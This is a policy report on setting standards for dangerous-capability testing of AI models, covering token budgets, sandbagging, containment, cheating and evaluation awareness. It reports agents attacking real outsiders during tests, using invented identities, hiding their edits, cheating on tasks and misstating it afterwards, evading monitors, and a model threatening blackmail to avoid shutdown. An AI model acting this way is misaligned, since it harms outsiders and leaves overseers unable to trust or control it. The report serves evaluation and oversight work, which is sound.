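AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports experiments by AISI and Irregular. Each organisation tested frontier models from November 2025 and earlier on some of its own secret hacking tasks. AISI capped each attempt at 50 million tokens, and Irregular capped each at 1,000 turns. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, AISI used a compaction tool that let models keep track of more of their earlier work.

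Larger token budgets helped newer models more than older ones, though both improved. About 8% of AISI's tasks took between 10 million and 50 million tokens to solve, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have wrongly suggested that the models couldn't solve them. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 4 points, for example, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens adds about 17 points, and adding another 17 would take a billion tokens. AISI cautioned that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and that the software around the model may explain part of the gain.

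AISI's *More compute, more capability* followed in July with evidence from other fields. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) report the underlying experiments in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with ten attempts per task. In half the attempts, they told the model whether each answer it submitted was right. Models could submit up to 999 answers, and on most of the benchmarks an attempt succeeded if any answer was correct. The table shows the average gain when they raised the compute budget from the top of its usual published range.

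| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
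| HealthBench | Clinical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

These figures are not directly comparable with the gain of about 25% that AISI reported on the two software benchmarks in its July post, because the post measured from one million tokens and the table starts from budgets that were already large. The FrontierMath figure is the least reliable, since it comes from 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

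On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. According to AISI, this is because extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. Outside feedback also helps. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit further answers added 25 points when the researchers told it whether it was right, and 9 points when they didn't. An agency should therefore give a model the same feedback that its real user could provide. A hacker knows at once whether an attack has worked, but a novice with a chemistry question usually has nobody to check the answer.

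### What a standard should require

A score that is still rising when the token budget runs out is only a lower bound, so an evaluator needs to know whether it has levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues divide the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀(2), about 0.3, to get the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase. They count anything under one point as weak growth. If a model scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 63% at 50 million, the result is about 10 points, so the score is clearly still rising. The cut-off is strict. AISI's main hacking suite has 71 tasks with five attempts each, and two extra successes in the final doubling are enough to exceed it. All ten models AISI ran on this suite were still improving at 50 million tokens.

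A low token limit is particularly misleading for long tasks. AISI found that an agent needs more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer: thousands for a minute's work, millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones, one of AISI's simulated attacks, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

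Irregular has proposed choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten attempts at $4 each produce one success, ten at $10 produce five, and ten at $30 produce six. The cost per success is $40, then $20, then $50, so the $10 budget is the most economical. AISI suggests looking for this low point to avoid wasting money. That makes sense if the concern is a criminal who wants to limit costs, but testing at $10 per attempt misses the sixth success, which a hostile state would willingly pay for.

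Money is not currently the main obstacle to larger token budgets. AISI's attempts with a 50-million-token cap cost about $10 on average and at most $60. At that average, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 per model, though tasks that need billions of tokens would cost far more.

A standard could also set the budget in dollars. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, treats a model's score as a function of the money, time or tokens used, and notes that comparing an agent with a human worker requires a common unit such as dollars. As tokens become cheaper, the same budget would buy more of them and so continue to reflect what an attacker can afford. But the growing number of tokens would again distort the trend from year to year.

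The best solution is probably to require a curve of scores across different budgets instead of a single score. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report capability across a range of budgets and compare generations of models at the same budgets. A standard could require tests at, say, 2.5, 10 and 50 million tokens, keep those budgets for several years to show the trend, and add a larger one when scores are still rising at the top. A separate rule would set the budget for each kind of attacker. If a model passes the legal threshold at that budget, the extra duties apply. If it falls short but its score is still rising steeply, the regulator should not conclude that it would also fall short for an attacker with a larger budget.

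No official guide yet gives the numbers. The EU Code uses the word "adequate" and leaves the numbers to the developer. AISI is still working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether extra computing still lets a model do harder tasks. It also hopes to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs, but that remains an open problem.

### Models that hold back

Elicitation can fail if a model deliberately underperforms, which is known as sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this could arise. A model that recognises a test might avoid showing a dangerous ability, or a dishonest developer might train it to deceive the regulator. A developer could also cause sandbagging by accident, by trying to remove a dangerous ability but only hiding it.

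Evidence that models already sandbag in government tests is lacking. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that AISI searched the records of its past tests for overt signs of sandbagging and found none, though it did find some half-hearted refusals. The search took place in 2025, so it did not cover this year's models, and it might have missed subtle sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues divided researchers into a red team, which trained five models, and a blue team, which had to work out which of them were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Two of the models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers prove that the ability was there. The other three did not sandbag, but some had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team. The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts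 and use probes, which are simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity.

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the two sandbaggers and labeled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it caught the sandbagger it had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

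Reading transcripts failed largely because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model. Probes did better but raised false alarms over the odd habits. Later research has not solved the problem. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) cites work showing that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

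Another way to detect deliberate underperformance comes from clinical psychology. A patient who fakes memory loss on a two-choice test may score well below 50%, which is very unlikely unless they know the right answers and avoid them. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small language models told to underperform tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. This method would also miss a model that imitated a weaker one.

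Training worked much better than detection. After further training on a single correct example from the test, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. Some harmless models improved too, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. That is a serious problem for an investigator who wants to accuse a developer of cheating, but it matters much less to an agency that only needs to know what the model can do, because it can use the higher score either way. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now to remove possible sandbagging.

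The result may not apply to a model that sandbags for its own reasons, since password-locked models may be easier to unlock. In their commentary, *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, the researchers also concede that their sandbaggers were probably too similar to harmless models with ordinary elicitation problems. They could not estimate how often any method would work because they had only ten models, including five from a practice round, and one blue team.

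The training also has to use examples from the same test, because neither examples from other tests nor training against refusals worked. An agency would therefore need someone to write correct answers to its own dangerous questions, and open-ended tasks may have no single correct answer. It would also need the developer's permission to train the model, which is deeper access than permission to run it.

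## Running dangerous tests without harming outsiders

The steps that bring out a model's full hacking ability also make the test more dangerous. An agent with a command line, a large token budget and no safeguards has much of what a criminal would have. If it can also reach the internet, it can attack a real company while the evaluator believes the target is a replica.

The obvious precaution is to disconnect the test from the internet. For a generation, technology firms tested malware and new apps in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the program from affecting anything outside. But Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that, after several accidents this summer, AI companies were discussing whether to run some tests online. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the case for some controlled access: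 real attackers rely on the internet, so a test without it may miss what they could do with the model after release. Yet Irregular also traced most of the problems it found in its own tests to its controls on internet access.

Even very rare misbehaviour matters, because evaluators run these tests many times. AISI's main hacking suite takes 355 runs per model. If an agent attacked an outsider in one run in a thousand, the chance of at least one attack would be 1 − 0.999³⁵⁵, or about 30%. Across ten models, it would be about 97%.

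### The AISI incident of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes a routine exercise that went wrong. AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for agents to attack, with one it already used. It ran seven models on the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. The agents had to break into the network and retrieve a protected piece of data.

AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. Both choices were common in tests of this kind. The agents ran on virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none tried to break out.

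On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through a network that hides the source of traffic. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

AISI's review of all the runs found 19 unsanctioned actions. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI reported none from the remaining five models in their 44 combined runs.

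In the worst case, the Mythos 5 agent looked up the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people, some of them harmful, and tried to plant instructions for other people's AI coding tools. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

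AISI says it exists to uncover this kind of behaviour in controlled evaluations. The discovery was valuable, but this evaluation was poorly controlled. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, three days before the alert, which came from general security monitoring because the test itself had no monitoring. AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The vigilant people included a volunteer reviewer and a member of the public, neither of whom had agreed to take part in a test.

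### Why the agents attacked real people

The test was partly at fault. In a number of runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task seem impossible to solve within the agent's limits. But some agents attacked outsiders even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it as intended. OpenAI's own account also describes a gap in the prompt, which named the simulated networks as targets and listed several systems as out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI had not thought instructions on internet use clearly necessary for models trained to behave well. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and concedes that it was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

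In October AISI published a second investigation, this time into alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits set for it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test as a simulation, ran Mythos 5 in it, and asked the model questions about the test's scope. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, so confusion about what was real can't fully explain its behaviour. Models from other companies gave similar results, though the problems were most prominent in Mythos 5.

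Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat the attack in such a transcript as important evidence of an alignment failure, rather than dismiss it because the agent "thought it was a game".

Anthropic's earlier incidents were similar, except that the internet access was accidental. The three intrusions it disclosed in July happened in tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a preliminary diagnosis of two failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness in pursuing a narrow task. Anthropic also blamed the test set-up, because one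 fictional target had the same name as a real website.

Anthropic's first search of its records, covering roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth intrusion. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search left out a set of runs that also had internet access, including the January run in which the intrusion occurred. The company identified the intrusion in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case as severe. Searching afterwards can establish how often something happened, but it could not protect the organisation that Claude had broken into seven months earlier.

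Newer models have behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains the change. Until that is resolved, good behaviour in one test is a poor reason to loosen the controls on the next. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) likewise says that test environments have to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

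### AISI's three changes and what they cost

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that the institute had made the three changes it promised in August and could resume most of its evaluations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported the work.

First, AISI staff must now justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. AISI also committed to fine-grained network controls, which limit what an agent can reach. These controls reduce realism more than the other changes do. An evaluator can copy common hacking tools into the sandbox, but a real attacker could also look up an obscure error message or a flaw published that morning. A low score under tight controls is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe, and the evaluator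 should report what the agent could reach. Tighter access would also distort the trend between annual reports, as a change in token budget would.

The second change was live monitoring, which can flag or block an action while the test is running. Ending a run early affects the score. Suppose an agent solves 12 of 20 tasks and fails five, and the monitor stops the other three. Counting the stopped runs as failures gives a success rate of 60%, and leaving them out gives 71%. If the agent would have solved all three, the true rate is 75%. The evaluator should report the range from 60% to 75%, because a single number would hide how the stopped runs were counted, and that choice could decide whether the model crosses a legal threshold.

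Live monitoring may also become less reliable. A typical monitor is another AI agent that reads the tested agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When AISI told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

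Third, AISI changed how it designs tests. It now assumes that a capable model may exceed its remit, and limits in advance what the model could affect. It also checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. This reduces realism only slightly and probably improves the measurement, because a score on an impossible task doesn't measure ability. Explicit limits in the prompt might make an agent more timid than a criminal's agent would be, but that seems a minor drawback.

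AISI calls these changes the first phase of its work, and it had not resumed every evaluation by 1 October. The changes do not bind anyone else. AISI writes in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it hopes to develop practices that could later inform formal standards, but it is not trying to impose requirements on developers.

### Claude on real websites

A week after AISI's update, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Claude had run commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.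 Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, briefed the White House, notified each agency, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

An agent doesn't need advanced hacking skills to submit a form it shouldn't, so a government should apply safety rules to any test that connects an agent to real websites, including tests of ordinary office work. Rules that apply only to tests would still not cover the cases that arose from Anthropic's internal use of Claude.

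### A checklist for high-risk tests

A regime first has to define a high-risk test. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian government published in November 2026, covers hacking-related tests in which an agent can use tools, run code or reach credentials or networks, or in which the evaluator has weakened the model's safeguards. A regime could start from that definition, add any test with live internet access, and require the evaluator to meet the following conditions before starting. The time periods are suggestions.

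| Requirement | What the evaluator must have in place | Published source or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Written reason for each permission | Why the test needs internet access, each tool and each disabled safeguard | AISI requires justification for internet access; extending this to every permission, in writing, is an inference |
| Isolation | A sandbox with no internet access by default, checked before every evaluation; credentials that expire quickly | Published: Anthropic and *Securing AI testing environments* |
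| Clear scope and a solvable task | A prompt that states the targets and limits; proof that the intended solution works | Published: Anthropic; AISI also checks that tasks are solvable |
| Live monitoring | A monitor that knows the test's scope and can end a run | Published: AISI and Anthropic |
| Authority to stop | A rehearsed shutdown; a named person outside the test team who can order it | Rehearsal published: *Securing AI testing environments*; the named outsider is an inference |
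| Notice to those affected | A plan to contact them within 72 hours of discovery | AISI and Anthropic gave notice; the duty and the deadline are inferences |
| Public disclosure | A report within 30 days of discovery | Inference |

The most detailed published advice covers isolation and scope. Anthropic asks evaluators to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the test, under close human supervision and without internet access. Even a sealed sandbox can fail, as one did before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Anthropic also advises evaluators to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If a claim is false, the agent may conclude that the websites it can see are fake. The Australian guidance warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards,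 so written limits should supplement the physical ones.

The deadlines have the least support. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, but that deadline is for reports to officials, not to the public. Thirty days for a public report should be achievable, since AISI published its account seven days after the alert. The evaluator could leave out names and technical details where they would expose a weakness. Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations for that reason, and at their request.

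A deadline that runs from discovery also gives an evaluator a reason not to look for problems. Anthropic's fourth intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months, so under this rule the deadline would not have started to run until August. The regime should therefore also require evaluators to review the records of every high-risk run within a fixed time, perhaps a week. This requirement is also an inference, and it would be expensive for large test programmes unless software did most of the reading.

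Developers can currently set some of these conditions themselves. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to its practices. When an outside test of such a model needs internet access, Anthropic works with the evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted limits. The practices are sensible, but they give a company influence over how realistically a government can test its product. A regime that wrote its own safety rules could decide how realistic the tests should be.

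## Detecting cheating and models that know they are being tested

Even a safely contained test can give a misleading result. The model may have reached the goal by a forbidden shortcut, so its score overstates its ability. It may also have recognised that it was being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness, and behaved differently from how it would in ordinary use. A pass rate doesn't reveal either problem, so the evaluator has to examine how the model got its result.

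### How often models cheat

AISI looked for cheating in its hacking tests, where a model has to find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated environment. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as going outside the scope of the task, or doing something the rules explicitly forbid, to reach the goal by a route the task should not permit. No prompt encouraged the models to cheat. An AI monitor read each run's reasoning and actions and labelled any attempts to cheat.

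All five models cheated in some runs. The rates below come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, which gives a count of cheating runs only for GPT-5.4. The other counts are the rates multiplied by the 475 runs per model reported in The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating, of 475 | Rate |
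|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60 | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 7.8% |

The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the test software for answers. In one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert, and AISI admits that it could have worked against less secure systems.

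AISI treats the rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cheating. The rates also include failed attempts, so a rate of 14.1% doesn't mean cheating added 14 points to a score. AISI staff review transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and they know of no successful cheating in those results, though some may have gone unnoticed.

Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable. They did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was not much more reliable. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much reasoning to write, and according to The Decoder it wrote none in 87% of its cheating cases. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would be cheating and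 then took it anyway.

In late 2025, CAISI had searched its past tests for cheating. On its internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws, some agents simply crashed the target server with a generic attack. NIST reported that at least 4.8% of runs on this benchmark succeeded by cheating. For Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the minimum estimates were 0.3% or less for each kind of cheating. These rates are not comparable with AISI's, because CAISI counted only cheats that produced a successful solution, and it tested older models.

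The two institutes also define cheating differently. CAISI considers it cheating when a model exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator built it, even if no rule forbids the exploit. CAISI's *Background* explains that a solution the evaluator did not intend spoils the measurement, whatever the model understood. This definition suits an agency that wants to measure a skill, while AISI's is more useful to one that wants to know whether a model respects limits.

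It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more often. AISI found no clear trend, but it tested only five models from two companies, which is too few to settle the question. It thinks training methods matter a great deal. CAISI cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic who gave models impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that the more capable ones generally cheated more often. Even if better models don't cheat more often, they may find cheats that are harder to spot.

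### Three scores from the same runs

Suppose the health ministry runs its hospital test 475 times and the automatic grader marks 285 runs as solved. A review then finds that 67 of those involved cheating. (AISI's 67 were attempts to cheat, but in this example all 67 succeeded.) The ministry can report three different scores.

| What happens to the 67 cheats | Calculation | Score | Question it answers |
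|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as solved | 285 / 475 | 60.0% | How often does the model reach the goal by any means? |
| Count them as failures | 218 / 475 | 45.9% | How often does it reach the goal within the rules? |
| Drop those runs | 218 / 408 | 53.4% | How often does it succeed in the runs where its success was not a cheat? |

The 60% is relevant to a real attack only if a criminal could use the same shortcuts. A criminal would attack a neighbouring machine that the test's rules put out of scope, but couldn't look up a walkthrough for breaking into a particular hospital, because nobody has posted one. The ministry would have to sort the cheats by type to know how much of the 60% applies to real attacks.

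The 45.9% figure is safest for a buyer who needs a system that follows instructions. For a regulator worried about misuse, it may be too low, since the model might have solved some of the 67 tasks without the shortcut. Dropping the cheated runs avoids that problem but assumes those tasks were no harder than the rest. Models probably cheat more when they are stuck, which would make 53.4% too high an estimate of what the model can do without cheating.

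The best solution is to close the loophole and repeat the 67 runs. If the model solved 13 of them without cheating, its score would be 231 out of 475, or 48.6%. If the legal threshold were 50%, the model would exceed it on two of the three original scores but not on the repeated test.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends discarding cheating runs if they are rare and having the scoring system mark them as failures if they are common. The choice hardly matters when there are only a few such runs, but here it changes the score by 7.5 points. A standard should therefore set the rule before anyone sees the results and require the evaluator to publish all the counts.

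Counting a cheat as a failure is fair only if the agent knew the rule. CAISI found that its own prompts had been both too loose and too strict. Its Cybench prompts did not forbid looking up answers, while its CVE-Bench prompts banned looking up "any additional information" about a flaw, although human researchers routinely inspect the source code. CAISI rewrote the prompts, and the CVE-Bench prompt now warns that crashing the server by some other route counts as a failure. CAISI also decided to run coding tests fully offline and to let hacking agents install software and visit only approved sites.

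### Reviewing the transcripts

The ministry needs good logs to find the 67 cheats. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent had at the start, including its instructions, tools and limits. If the evaluator doesn't log the instructions and limits, it can't later show that the agent broke them. The execution is the sequence of messages, tool calls and results, with the model's reasoning where the evaluator can get it. The outputs are the final answer and the grader's rubric and decision, which are logged because graders make mistakes too.

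Many transcripts are dozens of pages long, so staff can't read all 475. In April 2026, researchers from AISI, CAISI, METR and elsewhere published a shared method for dividing the work between people and software. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, recommend the following:

1. Decide what the review is for, such as checking that the hospital test worked as intended.
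2. Put the logs in a searchable database, and filter out incomplete runs and personal information.
3. Read a sample by hand. It should include passes and failures, as well as oddities such as suspiciously quick successes, runs that hit a limit, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.
4. Turn the question into signs that a reader could point to. "Did the agent cheat?" might become "Did it open a web page containing the flag?"
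5. Build a scanner, an automated detector that looks for those signs. It can be a keyword search or a language model with a written rubric.
6. Check the scanner's labels against human ones.
7. Use the results to fix tasks, repeat runs or analyse the model's behaviour.

A keyword search is inexpensive to run, but when the paper's researchers searched hacking tests for phrases such as "sorry" to find refusals, they missed some because models refused in so many different ways. A language model did far better, matching the human label in 99% of 400 samples. However, refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and one researcher supplied the labels. An evaluator shouldn't expect the same accuracy for subtle cheating.

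CAISI uses three language models to scan transcripts for cheating, according to its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Each model receives the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. It rates its confidence in any suspected cheating from 1 to 10 and lists the messages that support that rating, so that a person can find them quickly. CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. Giving the reviewing models the intended solution made them much more reliable, because flags can appear in many different places and an honest solution can look like a shortcut.

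CAISI found it useful to start with "overzealous" reviewers. Staff can throw out false alarms, but they may never see a case the scanner missed. For the same reason, validation has to include runs the scanner did not flag. Suppose it flags 80 of the ministry's 475 runs, and staff confirm 60 as cheats. The scanner's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 75%. Staff then read 79 of the other 395 runs, chosen at random, and find two more cheats. That suggests about ten among the 395, so the scanner caught roughly 60 of 70 cheats, a recall of 86%.

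Two cases are weak evidence for that estimate, and Dubois and colleagues list how large a validation sample should be as an open question. They advise that labellers should ideally not see the scanner's answers first, and that evaluators should validate the scanner again whenever they change the model behind it.

The purpose of a review also affects which mistakes are tolerable. When reviewers are looking for rare and serious acts, such as an agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues would focus on avoiding misses, since people can easily check the few alarms. Estimating a cheating rate is harder, because both false alarms and misses distort the estimate.

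Reviewing logs can raise scores as well as lower them. When Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from τ-bench's airline tasks, they found that faulty and ambiguous tasks had led evaluators to understate by nearly 50% how often frontier agents succeeded on all five attempts. An agency that reads only successful runs to look for cheating would miss such errors.

Evaluators often have little time before a release, and AISI warns that the extra checking delays results. It also warns that cheating can invalidate an evaluation entirely, and notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

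### Measuring evaluation awareness

Evaluators can check the same transcripts for signs that a model recognised the test. Dubois and colleagues published a scanner for this that answers yes, no or unsure, and records which details made the model suspicious and whether the model mentioned them only in its reasoning.

On 2 December 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may have considered this possibility without believing it. The figure is also hard to interpret without a baseline from real use, a comparison that Dubois and colleagues recommend. If the model also considered this possibility in 90% of its ordinary work, doing so would barely distinguish tests from real use.

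A low figure would not be reassuring either, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. AISI also found that models have become better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. Evaluators may also overlook a clue that reveals the test. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful requests, error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later.

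Developers can also look for awareness of being tested in a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states examines each transcript, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5.

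Anthropic's 43% and AISI's 96% are compatible, because the tests were different and Anthropic's criterion is much stricter. The 43% is arguably more worrying. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, for better or worse, so readers can't tell how far to discount the safety results.

### Whether such tests still tell us anything

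Critics argue that a model which recognises a safety test may show only how it behaves when it thinks it is being watched. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of two models on a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. An evaluator who saw only the 7% result would have greatly underestimated how often Fable 5.2 cheated without the added line. However, the comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

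Researchers at OpenAI found the opposite of what this argument would predict. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) tested how six models respond when they run into a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task, and compared their decisions with similar ones in production, meaning real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

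These results can be reconciled. In the added line, peralice told Fable 5.2 both that it was in a test and roughly what the test measured. On Hsu and Arnesen's account, the second piece of information could explain most of the effect. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a puzzle about ingenuity may bypass an obstacle that it would respect in a real company's network, and the test will then make it look less safe than it is. Consistent with this, Hsu and Arnesen found the largest gaps in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

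The finding covers six models and one family of tasks, and it depends on how well the researchers matched test decisions to production ones, so it can't be taken as a general defence of safety tests. Outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison, because the developer holds the production records. The finding also undermines confidence in the tests, because results that are too pessimistic are still wrong.

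Some criticisms would apply even if models never noticed a test. In July 2025, AISI researchers argued that many "scheming" evaluations, which look for models secretly doing things their users don't want, relied on anecdotes, lacked control conditions and drew exaggerated conclusions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* recounts the dispute. In one well-known example, from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, explained that the team had deliberately closed off the model's other options, for instance by adding that the chief executive was on a plane and couldn't be reached.

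Evan Hubinger, who also worked on the study, replied that he and his colleagues had always presented it as a stress test, not as normal behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, felt that critics were lumping better studies in with weaker ones. AISI had itself credited his 2024 paper with a strong control condition. Sören Mindermann, who also worked on the blackmail study, agreed that the field needed better experimental design but argued that it also needed quick, less rigorous exploration because models change so fast.

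Both sides are partly right, but they are defending different uses of the evidence. A single blackmail threat proves that a model can behave this way in some circumstances, which is enough to justify further investigation. It is almost no evidence of how often the model would do so in an office, which is usually what a regulator needs to know.

According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company no longer relies on fixed tests alone. It also monitors models during training and deployment and uses adversarial audits, in which investigators search for bad behaviour. A government evaluator can run its own tests and audits, but would need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to see what models do in real use.

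Until it has that access, an agency can still measure how much a result depends on what the model is told about the test. It could run each safety test once as designed, once with the true purpose stated and once with a false purpose stated. If the rate of bad behaviour stays near 10% in all three versions, the result is more credible, although the model might still behave differently in real use. If the rate varies between 7% and 34%, the agency should publish the whole range. Good behaviour is weak evidence of safety if the model has recognised the test, but a model that breaks the rules while it suspects a test has still broken them, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked real people that it took to be simulated.

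## Calculating how certain a result is

Luck can make a model's score misleading even when the test is well built and the model takes it honestly. In the health ministry's hacking test, the final set-up solved 14 of 24 unseen tasks, or 58%. With so few tasks, a model with a true success rate of 40% or 75% could plausibly have got the same score. An official who sees only "58%" can't tell how precise the measurement is.

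Evaluators usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. Before calculating one, they have to decide which true value they want to estimate. If they then repeated the whole test many times with fresh items and recalculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain that value.

### These items or all such tasks

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) is mainly about this choice. It distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all potential items like them.

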